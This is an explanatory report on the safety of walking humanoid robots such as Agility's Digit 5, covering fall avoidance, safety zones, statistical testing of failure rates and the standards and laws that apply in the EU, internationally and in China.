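Earlier versions of Digit had to work behind physical barriers. Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, is meant to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people with sensors and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. According to the same article, legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

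Sitting brings the body closer to the ground, so less can go wrong if the robot loses power. It also replaces walking, which may be chaotic, with a posture in which the robot can settle to a point. Sitting down is the difficult part, because the robot has to be able to do it from any moment of its gait. Engineers should therefore trigger the manoeuvre at many different moments and record how often it fails. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the public evidence for Digit 5, which consists of the company's statements and a promotional video. Neither provides a failure rate.

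The robot also has to finish sitting down before a person comes within range of a fall. Suppose it takes two seconds to sit down and could fall 1.6 metres in any direction. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time, so the robot has to detect them at least 4.6 metres away. In a warehouse with tall shelves, people often appear much closer than that.

Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on protection outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a hand-held device that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that detect things that the robot's own sensors miss. Sensors on the walls, for example, could detect a person behind a shelf before the robot can. The hand-held device depends on someone noticing the danger. If they need one second to react, a robot moving at 1.4 metres per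 second travels 1.4 metres before it begins to stop.

Prather and Keller suggest a wider safety zone around a humanoid than around a robot arm, because the humanoid may fall into it. In their example, the zone's radius equals the robot's height, and its shape changes with the robot's velocity. If someone enters, the robot stands almost motionless with both feet on the ground, posed so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power. They offer this as an illustration, not a finished rule. With people on both sides, there may be no safe direction for the robot to fall.

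Force limits are meant for cases where contact happens anyway. In collaborative work, an arm is allowed to touch a person if the force and pressure stay below the pain threshold. Slowing the arm makes these limits easier to meet, because reducing its speed from 2.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts the energy of an impact to one twenty-fifth.

These limits do not transfer easily to humanoids. An arm that touches someone can stop and stay still, but a humanoid that stops moving may fall on them, and a 66-kilogram robot weighs about 650 newtons. Prather and Keller say suitable contact limits for humanoids are completely unknown. The existing limits also assume the person is working with the robot on purpose, so they do not cover a passer-by. Padding, airbags and overhead support frames can reduce the harm of a fall without relying on the policy.

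### Testing runs that nobody can predict

Even for a chaotic robot, engineers can estimate the share of runs that end in harm. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 2,500 runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.12 per cent. A single failure in those runs would raise this limit to 0.19 per cent.

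This protection is weaker than it may seem, because a robot that does 100 tasks a day and fails in 0.12 per cent of them would fail about every eight days. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how serious a failure is, for example whether the robot drops a box or falls onto a child.

The formula requires independent runs. In a simulation without randomness, 2,500 runs from the same starting state count as one trial. With a chaotic policy, tiny changes to the starting state produce different runs, but only after the prediction horizon has passed, so a fall in the first half-second would happen in nearly all of the runs or nearly none. Engineers therefore have to vary the starting states widely, even for a chaotic robot.

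Runs that share conditions are also less independent. If the 2,500 runs use only five floors, they provide a sample of five for estimating what share of floors is dangerous. Even if the robot never falls in these runs, as many as 45 per cent of floors could still cause falls.

A limit on the failure rate estimated from trials applies only to the conditions that engineers sampled. Shi and colleagues' 1,000 random trials would put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent for random pushes. That figure can be correct even though the robot fell every time under adversarial attack.

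Rare conditions can slip through in the same way. Suppose that someone shoves the robot in 1 per cent of runs and that it falls in a tenth of those. The overall failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and there is an 8 per cent chance that 2,500 ordinary runs contain no fall at all. A separate test of 100 shoves would produce about ten. A reasonable plan would be:

1. Define harm as events that instruments can record, such as a fall, a contact above a set force or an approach within a set distance.
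2. Estimate how often each condition will occur at work, including loads, floors, lighting and the ways in which people approach.
3. Run random trials in those proportions, and calculate a limit for the overall failure rate.
4. Test rare but dangerous conditions separately, with enough trials to estimate a failure rate for each.
5. Search for failures with an adversary, but keep the results out of the overall rate, because the adversary does not choose conditions as often as they occur at work.
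6. Repeat the tests after any change to the policy. Rahn and colleagues found that a single training update can introduce sudden failures.

Prather and Keller propose test methods that would fit into such a plan, including pushes while the robot stands still, walking on slopes, carrying loads and recovering from deliberate falls. They acknowledge that there are far more possible combinations than anyone could write tests for, and that nobody has proved that success in the tests carries over to real work.

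Trials alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that engineers expect of safety equipment. The most important safety functions of industrial arms usually have to meet performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million hours without such a failure. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in total, according to Claims Journal, and earlier versions of its Digit robot worked behind barriers.

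Engineers normally meet the requirement by calculation, using the known failure rates of components. Automation World reports that Digit's safety controller meets performance level d, but that rating covers the controller's safety functions and does not mean that the robot falls less than once in a million hours. Prather and Keller explain that the method suits balance poorly because a humanoid's movements and surroundings can make it fall even when every component works. They recommend measuring the success rate of whole behaviours as well, and point to the car industry, where a separate standard covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

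### What the standards and the law require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, requires performance level d for its most critical safety functions. Its limits on contact force apply to single arms. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard does not address the risks of mobility. It does not require evidence that a walking robot keeps its balance, because it was written for robots whose base does not tip over.

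A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in the words of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "could become unstable in the absence of power", including two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines. The project page lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished and had no announced date. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028.

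The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not have covered the humanoid that kicked a child at an amusement park. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will deal with how companies integrate the covered robots into their sites. According to the public summary, the standard will cover all significant hazards, but the summary mentions no particular stability test, so it is too early to know what evidence the final version will require.

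The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027, probably well before ISO 25785-1 appears. Of the three, it comes closest to requiring evidence of stability. The manufacturer's instructions must state the conditions in which the machine meets the stability requirement, including during use, testing and foreseeable breakdowns, and describe the risks that remain despite the safeguards. In machinery law, however, stability means that a machine does not overturn, fall or move uncontrollably. A chaotic robot that stays upright could therefore meet the requirement, while one whose trajectories converge only within a narrow basin of attraction might not.

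The regulation also requires a way to disconnect the machine from all its energy sources. Some circuits may stay connected, for example to hold parts in place, if the manufacturer takes special steps to protect operators. This exception might apply to a robot that needs power to stay upright, although its wording does not mention balance.

Some learned systems need an independent assessment. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" and machines that contain such systems. It is less clear whether this covers a walking policy that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The answer may also depend on whether balance counts as a safety function, as Prather and Keller argue it should.

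The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies high-risk requirements directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and that the main technical requirements will move into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, say the European Commission has until August 2028 to make the transfer, and they worry that workers will have weaker protection in the meantime.

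According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements must reflect risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. Incident reports could eventually supply some of the accident data missing for humanoids, especially if companies also report operating hours.

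China is at an earlier stage. 周 and 张 (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that the industry ministry is consulting on whether to start developing mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December 2026, and there are no final requirements yet.

None of the published rules requires a Lyapunov exponent, a stability certificate or any other proof that closed-loop trajectories converge. Prather and Keller found in 2025 that no published standard included a way to measure a humanoid's balance. For now, a manufacturer could support its stability claims under the Machinery Regulation by reporting the largest pushes, steepest slopes and heaviest loads that the robot withstood in repeated tests. A buyer could compare those figures with conditions on the factory floor, which is hard to do with a Lyapunov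 exponent.
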